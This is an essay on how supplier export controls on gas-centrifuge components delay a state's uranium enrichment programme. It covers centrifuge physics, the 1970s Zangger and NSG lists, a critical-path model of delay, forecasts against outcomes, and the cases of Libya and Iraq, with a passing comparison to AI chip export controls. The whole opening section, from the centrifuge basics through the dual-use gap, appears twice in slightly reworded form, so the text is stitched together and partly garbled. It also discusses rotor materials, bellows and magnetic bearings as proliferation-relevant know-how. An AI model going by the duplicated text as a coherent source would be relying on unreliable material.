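# How long component chokepoints delay a determined state's uranium enrichment programme

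## What a gas centrifuge is made of and how its parts came under control

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and nuclear weapons generally use uranium enriched to around 90 per cent. Because the same kind of plant can make both, the states whose firms produce enrichment equipment have tried since the 1970s to slow the spread of enrichment by licensing exports and refusing some sales, a practice known as supplier controls. They have mainly looked for chokepoints, which are inputs that a programme needs and few suppliers can provide, so that refusing a sale can delay the programme. Pakistan and Iran both built enrichment plants despite such refusals, and their history is the main evidence on how long a refusal delays a programme. Governments that now restrict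 exports of AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models at scale, rely on the same mechanism.

### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

Uranium-235 and the far more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a separator has to use the difference in their weight, which is about one per cent. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes a hollow cylinder, the rotor, that turns at very high speed with uranium hexafluoride gas inside. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slower circulation along the length of the rotor then carries the lighter isotope towards one end and the heavier towards the other, which multiplies the effect several times over. Two streams leave the machine, one enriched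 in uranium-235 and one depleted.

A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and slowly. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the depleted stream. This is still much better than gaseous diffusion, the older method, which achieved a factor of 1.004 at best. The gas passes through at a rate of milligrams per second. Plants therefore pipe centrifuges together in cascades, with machines in series to raise the enrichment level and machines in parallel to raise the quantity. A production plant may need thousands of machines, and therefore thousands of each critical part plus spares, which is far more than the one smuggled crate of components that can start a programme.

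Engineers measure what a machine or a plant accomplishes in separative work units (SWU). The SWU is a measure of effort, though not of energy. It compares the material that comes out with the material that went in:

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The physicist Paul Dirac derived the function V, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one. ΔU is the gain in purity, weighted by quantity. A centrifuge's capacity is measured in SWU per year. A plant's capacity is roughly the capacity of one centrifuge times the number working, so a state can increase it by building more centrifuges or better ones.

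Dirac also showed that the maximum separative work a centrifuge can do rises in direct proportion to the rotor's length and with the fourth power of its wall speed. Real machines fall short of this maximum, and Wood and colleagues put the practical dependence on speed closer to the square. A rotor whose wall moves 20 per cent faster would therefore yield about 44 per cent more separative work in practice, and about twice as much in theory. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* traces the machines of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company founded in 1971, from early aluminium and steel models that produced 1 SWU a year or less to carbon fibre models approaching 100 SWU a year by 2004.

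### The rotor, the bellows and the upper bearing

A rotor tears itself apart if it spins too fast. The highest speed its wall can reach is roughly the square root of the ratio of the material's tensile strength to its density, so doubling the speed takes a material with four times that ratio. This is why centrifuge builders moved from aluminium alloys to maraging steel, a very strong steel also used in aerospace, and then to carbon fibre composite, a light, strong material made of carbon fibres set in resin. Few firms make these materials to the necessary standard. They are also hard to work, because a rotor must be almost perfectly balanced. Even gas condensing on the wall can unbalance the rotor enough to crash the machine.

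A long rotor is also hard to bring up to speed, because it has natural bending frequencies and at certain speeds the bending builds on itself. A builder can keep the rotor short enough that it never reaches the lowest of these speeds, and such machines are called subcritical. Or the builder can join several short tubes with bellows, flexible joints that absorb some of the bending as the rotor accelerates through the dangerous speeds. The bellows has to flex yet withstand the same spinning forces as the tubes, so it is usually made of maraging steel, which can do both. A programme that cannot obtain or form this steel has reason to settle for short rotors and accept the loss of output.

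The lack of a bearing that could reliably survive high speeds held up centrifuge enrichment for years. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated chlorine isotopes by centrifuge in 1934, and the wartime Manhattan Project tried to enrich uranium the same way. After the war, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, solved the bearing problem by standing the rotor on a small pivot and steadying it with a magnetic bearing. He repeated the work in Virginia after his release in 1956, and the designs that Urenco and the United States developed descend from it. In the upper bearing, a ring magnet holds the top of the rotor in place without touching it, so there is almost no friction and nothing to wear out. An ordinary magnet will not do because the ring needs a strong and even field, which depends on both the magnetic alloy and how carefully the manufacturer shapes and magnetises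 it.

### The lists of the 1970s

None of these parts was under international control when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty forbade its members to supply other states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material, unless safeguards applied. Safeguards are the inspections and material accounts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty didn't define "especially designed or prepared", so a committee of fifteen supplier states, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle its meaning. The IAEA published the committee's list in September 1974. The committee's own history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), explains that it is called a "trigger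 list" because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for safeguards. The list made safeguards a condition of sale but did not ban any exports, and the committee's understandings had no force in international law.

The list's limits were already clear when it appeared. In May 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device with the help of a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. France, a major exporter, belonged to neither the treaty nor Zangger's committee. The United States therefore invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to a new forum, which met in London from 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members, fifteen by 1977, agreed on guidelines that adopted the Zangger list with small additions. Buyers had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion and to protect them physically. They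 could not use a supplied plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers were to exercise "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives, including recently opened files, to argue that this first NSG was unfinished and that its members knew it. They disagreed mainly about full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and material instead of only those connected with the sale. Without them, a state could import an inspected reactor and build an uninspected enrichment plant beside it. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven members in favour and two more willing to agree if France did.

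France refused. It had told the Americans at the outset that it would accept no institution to formalise an agreement. Its officials regarded the treaty as discriminatory, followed Charles de Gaulle's independent foreign policy, and wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that vetted exports to communist states. They were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier won business by being laxer than the rest, and they agreed to the guidelines in that limited form. Britain tried a compromise in which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself be safeguarded, but the Americans doubted that it would work.

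American priorities changed when Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977. His administration concentrated on reprocessing, which chemically extracts plutonium, the other route to a bomb, from spent reactor fuel. It wanted France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, which France did, and it launched an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, hoping to persuade other governments that reprocessing was unnecessary. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. France saw no use in further NSG meetings and feared the reaction of developing countries, which suspected a cartel. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted the meetings to continue. The NSG held a full meeting on 20 and 21 September 1977 and, apart from a working group the following year, did not meet again until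 1991.

### The dual-use gap

Many of the things a centrifuge programme buys are dual-use items, goods with ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group called them "grey area" goods in the 1970s but stopped meeting before they had seriously discussed them, although France had not been the obstacle on this issue. A British official said in 1979 that treating every such export as sensitive would penalise British industry, while accepting any plausible story from a buyer would allow some of the goods to be diverted. The trigger list could not cover these goods because its legal basis was equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. A finished centrifuge rotor fits that description, but the steel or fibre that goes into it and the machine tool that shapes it do not.

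Britain had signs as early as 1976 that Pakistan was trying to buy uncontrolled electrical equipment for centrifuges. It had no group to take the matter to, so it controlled its own exports in 1978 and then approached other supplier governments individually. In 1981 it proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, which was still meeting, and in February 1984 the committee added more detail on centrifuges to its list. The NSG's list did not change during this period. Stewart judges that coverage of dual-use goods in these years was slow, ad hoc and very uneven between countries, and that a functioning NSG would probably have done better.

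France and Carter may not explain the whole gap. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, gives a different account, written by a Polish ambassador who attended meetings in the 1970s and chaired the one in 1992. According to Strulak, the Cold War had little to do with the gap, since governments from both blocs tried to revive the group and failed. They failed because some suppliers did not want stricter conditions on their exports. The dates when members adopted full-scope safeguards on their own lend this some support. Canada did so in 1976 and the United States in 1978, but Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990, so France was not alone in selling on easier terms. Even in Britain, a trade official accepted the 1978 controls only with open misgivings about their effect on other trade. Stewart has better documents on why the meetings stopped, but Strulak's explanation seems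 to me more useful for understanding why they took so long to start again.

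## What a gas centrifuge is made of and how its parts came under control

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and nuclear weapons generally use uranium with around 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can make both. Since the 1970s the states whose firms produce enrichment equipment have therefore tried to slow its spread by licensing exports and refusing some sales, a practice known as supplier controls. They have looked above all for chokepoints, which are inputs that a programme needs and that few suppliers can provide, so that a refusal can delay the programme. Pakistan and Iran both built enrichment plants despite such refusals, and their history is the main evidence on how long a refusal delays a programme. Governments that now restrict exports of AI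 chips, the processors built for training or running AI models at scale, rely on the same mechanism.

### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

Uranium-235 and the far more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a separator has to use the difference in their weight, which is about one per cent. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe a hollow cylinder, the rotor, spinning at very high speed with uranium hexafluoride gas inside. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A slower circulation along the rotor carries the lighter isotope towards one end and the heavier towards the other, greatly increasing the separation. Two streams leave the machine, one enriched and one depleted.

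A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the depleted stream, compared with 1.004 times at best for gaseous diffusion, the older method. Each machine also processes only milligrams of gas per second. Plants therefore pipe centrifuges together in cascades, with machines in series to raise the enrichment level and machines in parallel to raise the quantity. A production plant may need thousands of machines, so one smuggled crate of components can start a programme but falls far short of supplying the thousands of each critical part, plus spares, needed to finish it.

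Engineers measure what a machine or a plant accomplishes in separative work units (SWU). The SWU is a measure of effort, though not of energy. It compares the material that comes out with the material that went in:

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. The function V, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either one. ΔU is the gain in purity, weighted by quantity. A centrifuge's capacity is measured in SWU per year, and a plant's capacity is roughly that figure times the number of working machines, so a state can increase capacity by building more centrifuges or better ones.

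Dirac also calculated the maximum separative work one centrifuge can do, which rises in direct proportion to the rotor's length and with the fourth power of the speed of its wall. Real machines fall short of this maximum, and Wood and colleagues estimate that their output rises with something closer to the square of the speed. A rotor whose wall moves 20 per cent faster would therefore yield about 44 per cent more separative work in practice, and about twice as much in theory. Doubling the length doubles the output. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* traces the machines of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company founded in 1971, from early aluminium and steel models that produced 1 SWU a year or less to carbon fibre models approaching 100 by 2004.

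### The rotor, the bellows and the upper bearing

A rotor that spins too fast tears itself apart. The highest speed its wall can reach is approximately the square root of the ratio of the material's tensile strength to its density, so doubling the speed requires four times the ratio. This is why centrifuge builders moved from aluminium alloys to maraging steel, a very strong steel also used in aerospace, and then to carbon fibre composite, a strong, light material made of carbon fibres set in resin. Few firms make these materials to the necessary standard. They are also hard to make into rotors, which need near-perfect balance. Even gas condensing on the wall can unbalance a rotor enough to crash the machine.

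Length creates a separate problem because a long tube has natural bending frequencies, and as it speeds up it passes through rates of rotation at which the bending builds on itself. A builder can keep the rotor short enough never to reach the lowest of these rates, or join several short tubes with bellows, flexible joints that damp the bending while the rotor accelerates through the dangerous speeds. The thin metal of the bellows has to flex and yet withstand the same spinning forces as the tubes, and maraging steel can do both. A programme that cannot obtain or form this steel has reason to settle for short rotors and accept the loss of output.

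The lack of a reliable bearing delayed the gas centrifuge for years. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated chlorine isotopes by centrifuge in 1934, and the wartime Manhattan Project tried to enrich uranium the same way, but nobody had a bearing that could reliably survive such speeds. After the war Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, solved the problem by combining a pivot with a magnetic bearing. He repeated the work in Virginia after his release in 1956, and it led to a new generation of machines in the United States and the Urenco countries. In the upper bearing, a ring magnet steadies the top of the rotor without touching it, which nearly eliminates friction and prevents wear. The ring needs a strong and even field, which depends on the magnetic alloy and on how carefully the manufacturer shapes and magnetises the ring.

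### The lists of the 1970s

None of these parts was under international control when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The treaty forbade its members to supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material to states without nuclear weapons, unless safeguards applied. Safeguards are the inspections and material accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared", so a committee of fifteen supplier states, led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle its meaning. The IAEA published the committee's list in September 1974. It is called the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for safeguards, according to the committee's own history, reprinted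 in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The list did not ban any exports, and the committee's understandings were not binding under international law.

The list's limits were already clear when it appeared. In May 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device, made with the help of a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and took no part in Zangger's committee. The United States therefore invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to a new forum, which met in London from 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members, fifteen by 1977, agreed on guidelines that adopted the Zangger list with small additions. Buyers had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion and to protect them physically. An enrichment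 plant built with supplied technology was not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Suppliers were also to exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives, including recently opened files, to argue that this first NSG was unfinished. Members disagreed mainly over full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities and material instead of only those connected with the sale. Without them, a state could buy an inspected reactor from abroad and build an uninspected enrichment plant beside it. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven members in favour and two more willing to accept them if France did.

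France refused, having told the Americans at the outset that it would not accept an institution to formalise an agreement. Its officials regarded the treaty as discriminatory, felt bound by Charles de Gaulle's independent foreign policy, and wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that vetted exports to communist states. They were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier won business by being laxer than the rest, and they agreed to the guidelines in that limited form. Britain suggested a compromise in which any facility that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards, but this did not settle the matter.

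American priorities changed after Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977. His administration concentrated on reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. Carter's officials pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and France agreed. They also launched an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle to try to persuade other governments that reprocessing was unnecessary. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had shelved the question of full-scope safeguards. France thought further NSG meetings were useless and feared the reaction of developing countries, which suspected the suppliers of ganging up on them. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to continue. The last full meeting was on 20 and 21 September 1977, and apart from a working group the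 following year, the NSG did not meet again until 1991.

### The dual-use gap

The quarrel over safeguards also stopped work on controlling dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones and include many of the things a centrifuge programme buys. NSG members called them "grey area" goods and stopped meeting before they had seriously discussed them. A British official said in 1979 that treating every such export as sensitive would penalise British industry, while accepting any reasonable-sounding story from a buyer would allow some of the goods to be diverted. The trigger list did not cover these goods because it was limited to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, which includes a finished centrifuge rotor but not the steel or fibre that goes into it or the machine tool that shapes it.

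Britain had signs as early as 1976 that Pakistan was trying to buy uncontrolled electrical equipment for centrifuges. It had no group in which to raise the matter, so in 1978 it moved to control its own exports and approached other supplier governments one at a time. In 1981 it proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, which had kept meeting, and in February 1984 the committee added more detail on centrifuges to its list. The NSG's list did not change during this period. Stewart judges that coverage of dual-use goods in these years was slow, ad hoc and very uneven between countries, and thinks a functioning NSG would likely have come to coordinate it.

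France and Carter may not explain the whole gap in meetings. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, blames commercial interests instead. Strulak was a Polish ambassador who attended meetings in the 1970s and chaired the 1992 meeting. He gives the Cold War little weight because governments from both blocs tried to revive the group, and says they failed because some suppliers did not want stricter conditions on their exports. The dates at which members adopted full-scope safeguards on their own give this some support. Canada did so in 1976 and the United States in 1978, but Japan waited until 1989 and Germany until 1990, so France was hardly alone in selling on easier terms. In Britain, a trade official accepted the 1978 controls only with open misgivings about their effect on other trade. Stewart has better documents on why the meetings stopped, but commercial reluctance probably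 does more to explain why they took so long to resume.

Suppliers had begun to agree by late 1990 that dual-use exports needed tighter control, and what they learned about Iraq during and after the Gulf War broke the deadlock. Iraq had bought extensively for a secret weapons programme while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had acquired dual-use goods that no list covered and used them to make items that were on the trigger list. Twenty-six states met in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) announced on 3 April 1992 that 27 states had adopted guidelines for dual-use exports and a list of some 65 items. The same meeting made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. France, which joined the treaty that August, had dropped its objection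 to this condition.

The dual-use rules took effect on 1 January 1993, more than fifteen years after the last London meeting. Under these rules, suppliers should refuse a listed item if the buyer would use it in a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel cycle, or if the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Members notify one another of refusals and consult before selling what another member has refused, to stop a buyer turned away in one country from getting the item in another. In 2004 members added a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods that may be destined for a weapons programme. The trigger list now covers finished rotors and bellows, and the dual-use list covers maraging steel and high-strength carbon fibre.

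The group remains loose. *Non-proliferation, nuclear technology and peaceful uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) counts 48 participating states, which decide by consensus under guidelines that are not legally binding. Each government issues or refuses its own licences, and enforcement depends on how well the national customs service works. Many developing states still call the group a cartel.

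### Four effects of a control

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report for the US Congress, concluded that export controls cannot completely block proliferation and that their benefits are difficult to measure. It said that controls make a weapons programme harder and more expensive, and can give other policies time to work. A control can achieve one of these effects without achieving another.

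Denial means the state does not get the capability while the control holds. Delay is how much later a programme reaches a milestone than it would have without the controls. Higher cost includes middlemen's premiums and the expense of building factories to make what the state would rather have imported. Lower quality means the state gets its centrifuges, perhaps even on time, but with shorter rotors, weaker materials or more breakdowns.

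The most direct challenge to a policy of denial is Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), which argues that nearly all states can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without materials that export controls could withhold. Kemp also argues, according to MIT News, that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Iraq's experience suggests that building a centrifuge can still be difficult. Its effort began in 1987 and floundered until several German engineers helped, and it tested a machine only just before the war of January 1991. But the engineers supplied expertise, which controls on goods restrict only indirectly. If Kemp is right, controls on materials cannot stop a competent state from building a simple centrifuge, but they may limit how good that centrifuge is.

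How much that matters depends on what the state wants. Lower quality causes delay when the goal is a fixed capacity, because machines with half the output mean building and running twice as many. Higher cost may not delay the programme at all if the government is willing to pay. Wood and colleagues estimate that a country enriching its own reactor fuel at three times the market price would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of its nuclear power. They also note that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. A first weapon takes a small fraction of that capacity, so a government that wants one can accept centrifuges that no fuel company would run.

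## How delay is estimated

Delay is the time between the date a programme would have reached a milestone without the controls and the date it actually did. Only the actual date is on record, so every estimate of delay depends on a guess about the other. That guess usually affects the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2013 essay, Hymans argues that a counterfactual is plausible only if it needs no more than a "minimal rewrite" of events. He applies this rule to the popular question of when Iraq would have had a bomb if the Gulf War had not stopped it. For the Iraqi programme to run for another ten years, one has to assume that Iraq did not invade Kuwait, although Saddam Hussein's political needs and personality drove the invasion. One also has to assume that Saddam still believed in his nuclear scientists. Hymans thinks Saddam had given up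 on them, since the regime made its top nuclear workers stay in their facilities as human shields once the bombing began.

By this rule, supposing that a supplier had shipped one order of steel is a fair counterfactual. Supposing that no government had ever controlled centrifuge parts is much worse, because that would also have changed which states started programmes, which machines they chose and how openly they worked. Estimates for a single part therefore deserve more trust than estimates for export controls as a whole, although governments mostly want to know the effect of the controls as a whole.

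An estimate also needs a stated milestone, because a programme can have its first spinning machine on time and its plant years late. Hymans counts the years to a first nuclear test or a usable weapon, while Kemp's 2014 study is about getting centrifuges at all, so a delay estimated for one milestone can't be applied to the other.

### A three-year shortage that costs one year

Suppose a state building an enrichment plant needs a certain part in year 4, but suppliers refuse to sell it. Making the part at home or redesigning the machine to do without it, whichever is quicker, takes three years, so the shortage lasts until year 7. The rest of the plant, including the building, the power supply and the uranium hexafluoride, is ready in year 6. The three-year shortage therefore delays the programme by only one year, because the other work would have taken the first two years anyway.

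Engineers call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the critical path. Work off that path has some slack, here two years, and a shortage costs no time until it has used up the slack. Let n be the year in which the programme needs the part, w the number of years the way round takes, and r the year in which everything else is ready. Then

delay = (n + w) − r, or zero if the result is negative

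In the example, the delay is (4 + 3) − 6 = 1 year. The formula assumes that the part can be installed the day it arrives and that no further work depends on it, which would not be true of a component deep inside every centrifuge. If two years of assembly have to follow its arrival, the plant starts up in year 9 instead of year 6, so the same shortage delays it by the full three years.

If managers expect the refusal and start on a workaround a year early, the control causes no delay, though they still pay for the work. The control also causes no delay if bad management makes the rest of the plant slip to year 8, because the part then arrives a year before anyone can use it. An observer who saw only a refusal in year 4 and a plant in year 8 could easily attribute to the control a delay that the managers caused.

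The delays from several controls also can't simply be added together. If a second part is also needed in year 4 and takes two and a half years to replace, its shortage alone would delay the programme by half a year. But it adds nothing when the first shortage already lasts until year 7, so the total delay is one year, not one and a half. If both parts take three years to replace, lifting either control alone saves no time, while lifting both saves a year. An analyst who tested the controls one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that each had no effect.

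Outsiders can sometimes date both the refusal to supply a part and the first appearance of a home-made one, which tells them how long the replacement took. They seldom know how long the rest of the programme needed before it could use the part, because that depends on progress in every other workshop. Histories of a single scarce part therefore tend to give upper limits on the delay.

### Forecasts against outcomes

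A forecast of how long a programme would need can supply the missing date, and can then be compared with how long the programme actually took. Some of the earliest forecasts for centrifuges came from the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Its secret studies of 1960 and 1964, since partly declassified, appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

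The AEC had good reason to commission them. Zippe's centrifuge had worked in Virginia, West German and Dutch engineers were developing centrifuges openly, and Brazil had already bought some. In February 1960, an AEC official estimated that twenty to thirty other countries had the necessary skills.

Union Carbide's analysts sorted countries into three classes by industry and education. They estimated how long countries in each class would need to build a small, secret plant that could enrich enough uranium for a few weapons, and concluded that in general building one "would not be too difficult". The 1964 revision kept the three classes but gave separate figures for countries with and without some technical knowledge of American work.

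| Class of country | Examples | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast without knowledge of US work | 1964 forecast with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | about 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Y: limited industry | Brazil, Israel | about 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Z: little industry | Egypt | about 8 years, with help from a class X country | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with technical advisers and imported equipment |

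Class Y countries would also have had to import some hardware, according to the 1964 study. Its examples of class Z included Pakistan.

For the two richer classes, the gap between the last two columns implies that keeping American work secret would delay an industrial country by three years and a less industrial one by about two. The studies contain no comparable pair of figures for the delay from withholding parts rather than knowledge. The class Z forecast assumes foreign advisers, imported equipment and therefore willing sellers. That makes it the right kind of baseline for Pakistan, which began in 1975 with stolen European designs and bought its equipment abroad. If a programme took longer than the forecast nine years, the extra time would seem to be delay.

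The forecasts changed too much to be used for measuring delay. Between 1960 and 1964, the figure for an industrial country working alone rose from five years to eight. Union Carbide's 1960 figures of 5 and 6.5 years are close to the 5 and 7 it gave in 1964 for countries that knew something of American work, so it may have assumed such knowledge in 1960. If so, that unstated assumption changed the forecast by about three years, which is as long as many of the delays one would like to measure.

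The forecasts also did not get shorter when an experiment went well. The 1960 study treated the cascade as a large unsolved problem and noted no sign that anyone had successfully run even two connected centrifuges. Later that year, Union Carbide began building machines based on Zippe's design, partly to find out what they meant for the spread of nuclear weapons. According to a history by Kemp, quoted by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the machine within 15 months. They learned to make every component in-house and ran a cascade at 80 per cent efficiency.

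This suggests that making the parts of a basic centrifuge would have filled only a small share of the eight or nine years in the 1964 forecasts. It does not show that a country could have had a plant in 15 months, because the team started from a working design, had the backing of a large American nuclear contractor, and stopped at an experimental cascade. The rest of the forecast time presumably went on working out the design, building the plant, and making machines in quantity. In terms of the critical path, r was large, so a refusal of parts would have had to use up plenty of slack before it delayed the programme.

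Forecasts also tend to become too long as they age, because machine tools improve and technical information spreads. A figure from 1964 is probably too long for a programme that began in the 1980s, so a state that took nine years to complete such a programme may have been delayed even though it matched the forecast.

Measuring delay against intelligence forecasts tends to overstate it, because the forecasts often give the earliest date at which an adversary could have a weapon. That date assumes that nearly everything goes right, so almost any programme looks delayed by comparison. In January 2013 Israeli intelligence postponed its earliest date for an Iranian bomb, and Hymans notes that the service has described itself as tending to "cry wolf" about Iran. Part of the apparent delay in such a case comes from correcting an alarmist forecast.

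Even in hindsight, experts may not agree on how long a programme would have taken. After the Gulf War, inspectors examined Iraq's nuclear sites, and many knowledgeable observers concluded that Saddam had been within a few months of a bomb. The IAEA later estimated that he would have needed considerably longer. Officials in Washington thought the agency complacent, while Hymans thinks it still overstated what Iraq could do. A forecast for a programme that is still secret should have a very wide margin of error, since experts disagree this much about one whose buildings and equipment they could inspect.

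### Programmes that had no help

One way to estimate delay without forecasting is to study how countries that built centrifuges without help fared. Kemp did this using the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret studies by the American and British governments. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he puts the number of programmes at 21. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and examined the technical requirements of the centrifuge itself.

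Accounts of the study differ on how many countries succeeded without outside help. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a response to Kemp by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives thirteen of the twenty. The Nextgov news report *Expert* gives fourteen, and quotes Kemp as writing that they used "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Both figures are about two thirds of the total.

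Kemp says technology was once a real barrier to building centrifuges, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, it was largely gone by the time of the 1993 dual-use rules, so those rules could delay a programme that had chosen to buy its parts but could not deny it a basic centrifuge.

The time that unaided programmes took gives an upper limit on delay. If a state can make everything itself in five years, even a complete refusal of supplies can delay it by at most five years, and by less if it would have needed some of that time anyway. This limit applies only to the kind of centrifuge that the unaided countries built. According to both summaries of his study, Kemp accepts that controls restrict the spread of high-performance centrifuges. According to Jenkins, Kemp also accepts that controls make basic centrifuges harder to build and run, because states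 must develop them at home and spend time on troubleshooting. So he disagrees with defenders of controls partly about how long this extra work takes.

The comparison is weakest when it is made between countries. MIT News names Italy and Sweden among the countries that developed centrifuges independently, and Union Carbide had put Sweden in its most capable class. Their success is weak evidence of how long a much poorer state would need. A careful comparison would also match programmes for staff, money and urgency, but secret programmes rarely publish their budgets. Some of the unaided countries may have been in no hurry, in which case their times would overstate how long a government that badly wanted a bomb would need.

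David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, has long argued instead that the countries of most concern depend on foreign suppliers. The institute's *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* (2003) states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and concentrated on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) states that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years "depended importantly on foreign supplies". Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010), an account of a discussion with Albright and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, also reports that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely create programmes on their own.

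The counts cover different groups of countries, which makes them easier to reconcile. Kemp counted countries that developed centrifuges, many of which never built a weapon, whereas Albright and colleagues counted countries that wanted weapons, including those that took the plutonium route. The main disagreement is whether a state that buys bellows or magnets on the black market could make them itself. Albright takes the purchase as evidence that it cannot. But the state may be able to make them and buy them because buying is quicker, as any manufacturer does. On Albright's reading, w is long and controls can delay a programme by many years, whereas on Kemp's, w is no longer than the time needed to set up a workshop.

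To decide between the two readings, it would help to know whether a programme that was refused a part made it, changed the design, found another seller or stopped. A list of purchases cannot settle the question, however long it is. Kemp's general claim seems to me sound for the simple machine, because so many countries built one. It is much less secure for any particular government in a hurry, which is the case where delay matters most.

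### Libya and Iraq

Libya is the clearest example of a programme that had the parts for an enrichment plant but never built one. Its government bought what Hymans describes as a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had stolen centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. The project had made almost no progress when Muammar Qaddafi gave it up in 2003, and inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its original packing crates.

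Export controls caused no delay for the goods in those crates. Libya had got round the controls, and it never reached r, the date on which the rest of the programme would be ready. Kemp also treats Libya as a state held back by its own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions, and thinks the same may be true of Iraq.

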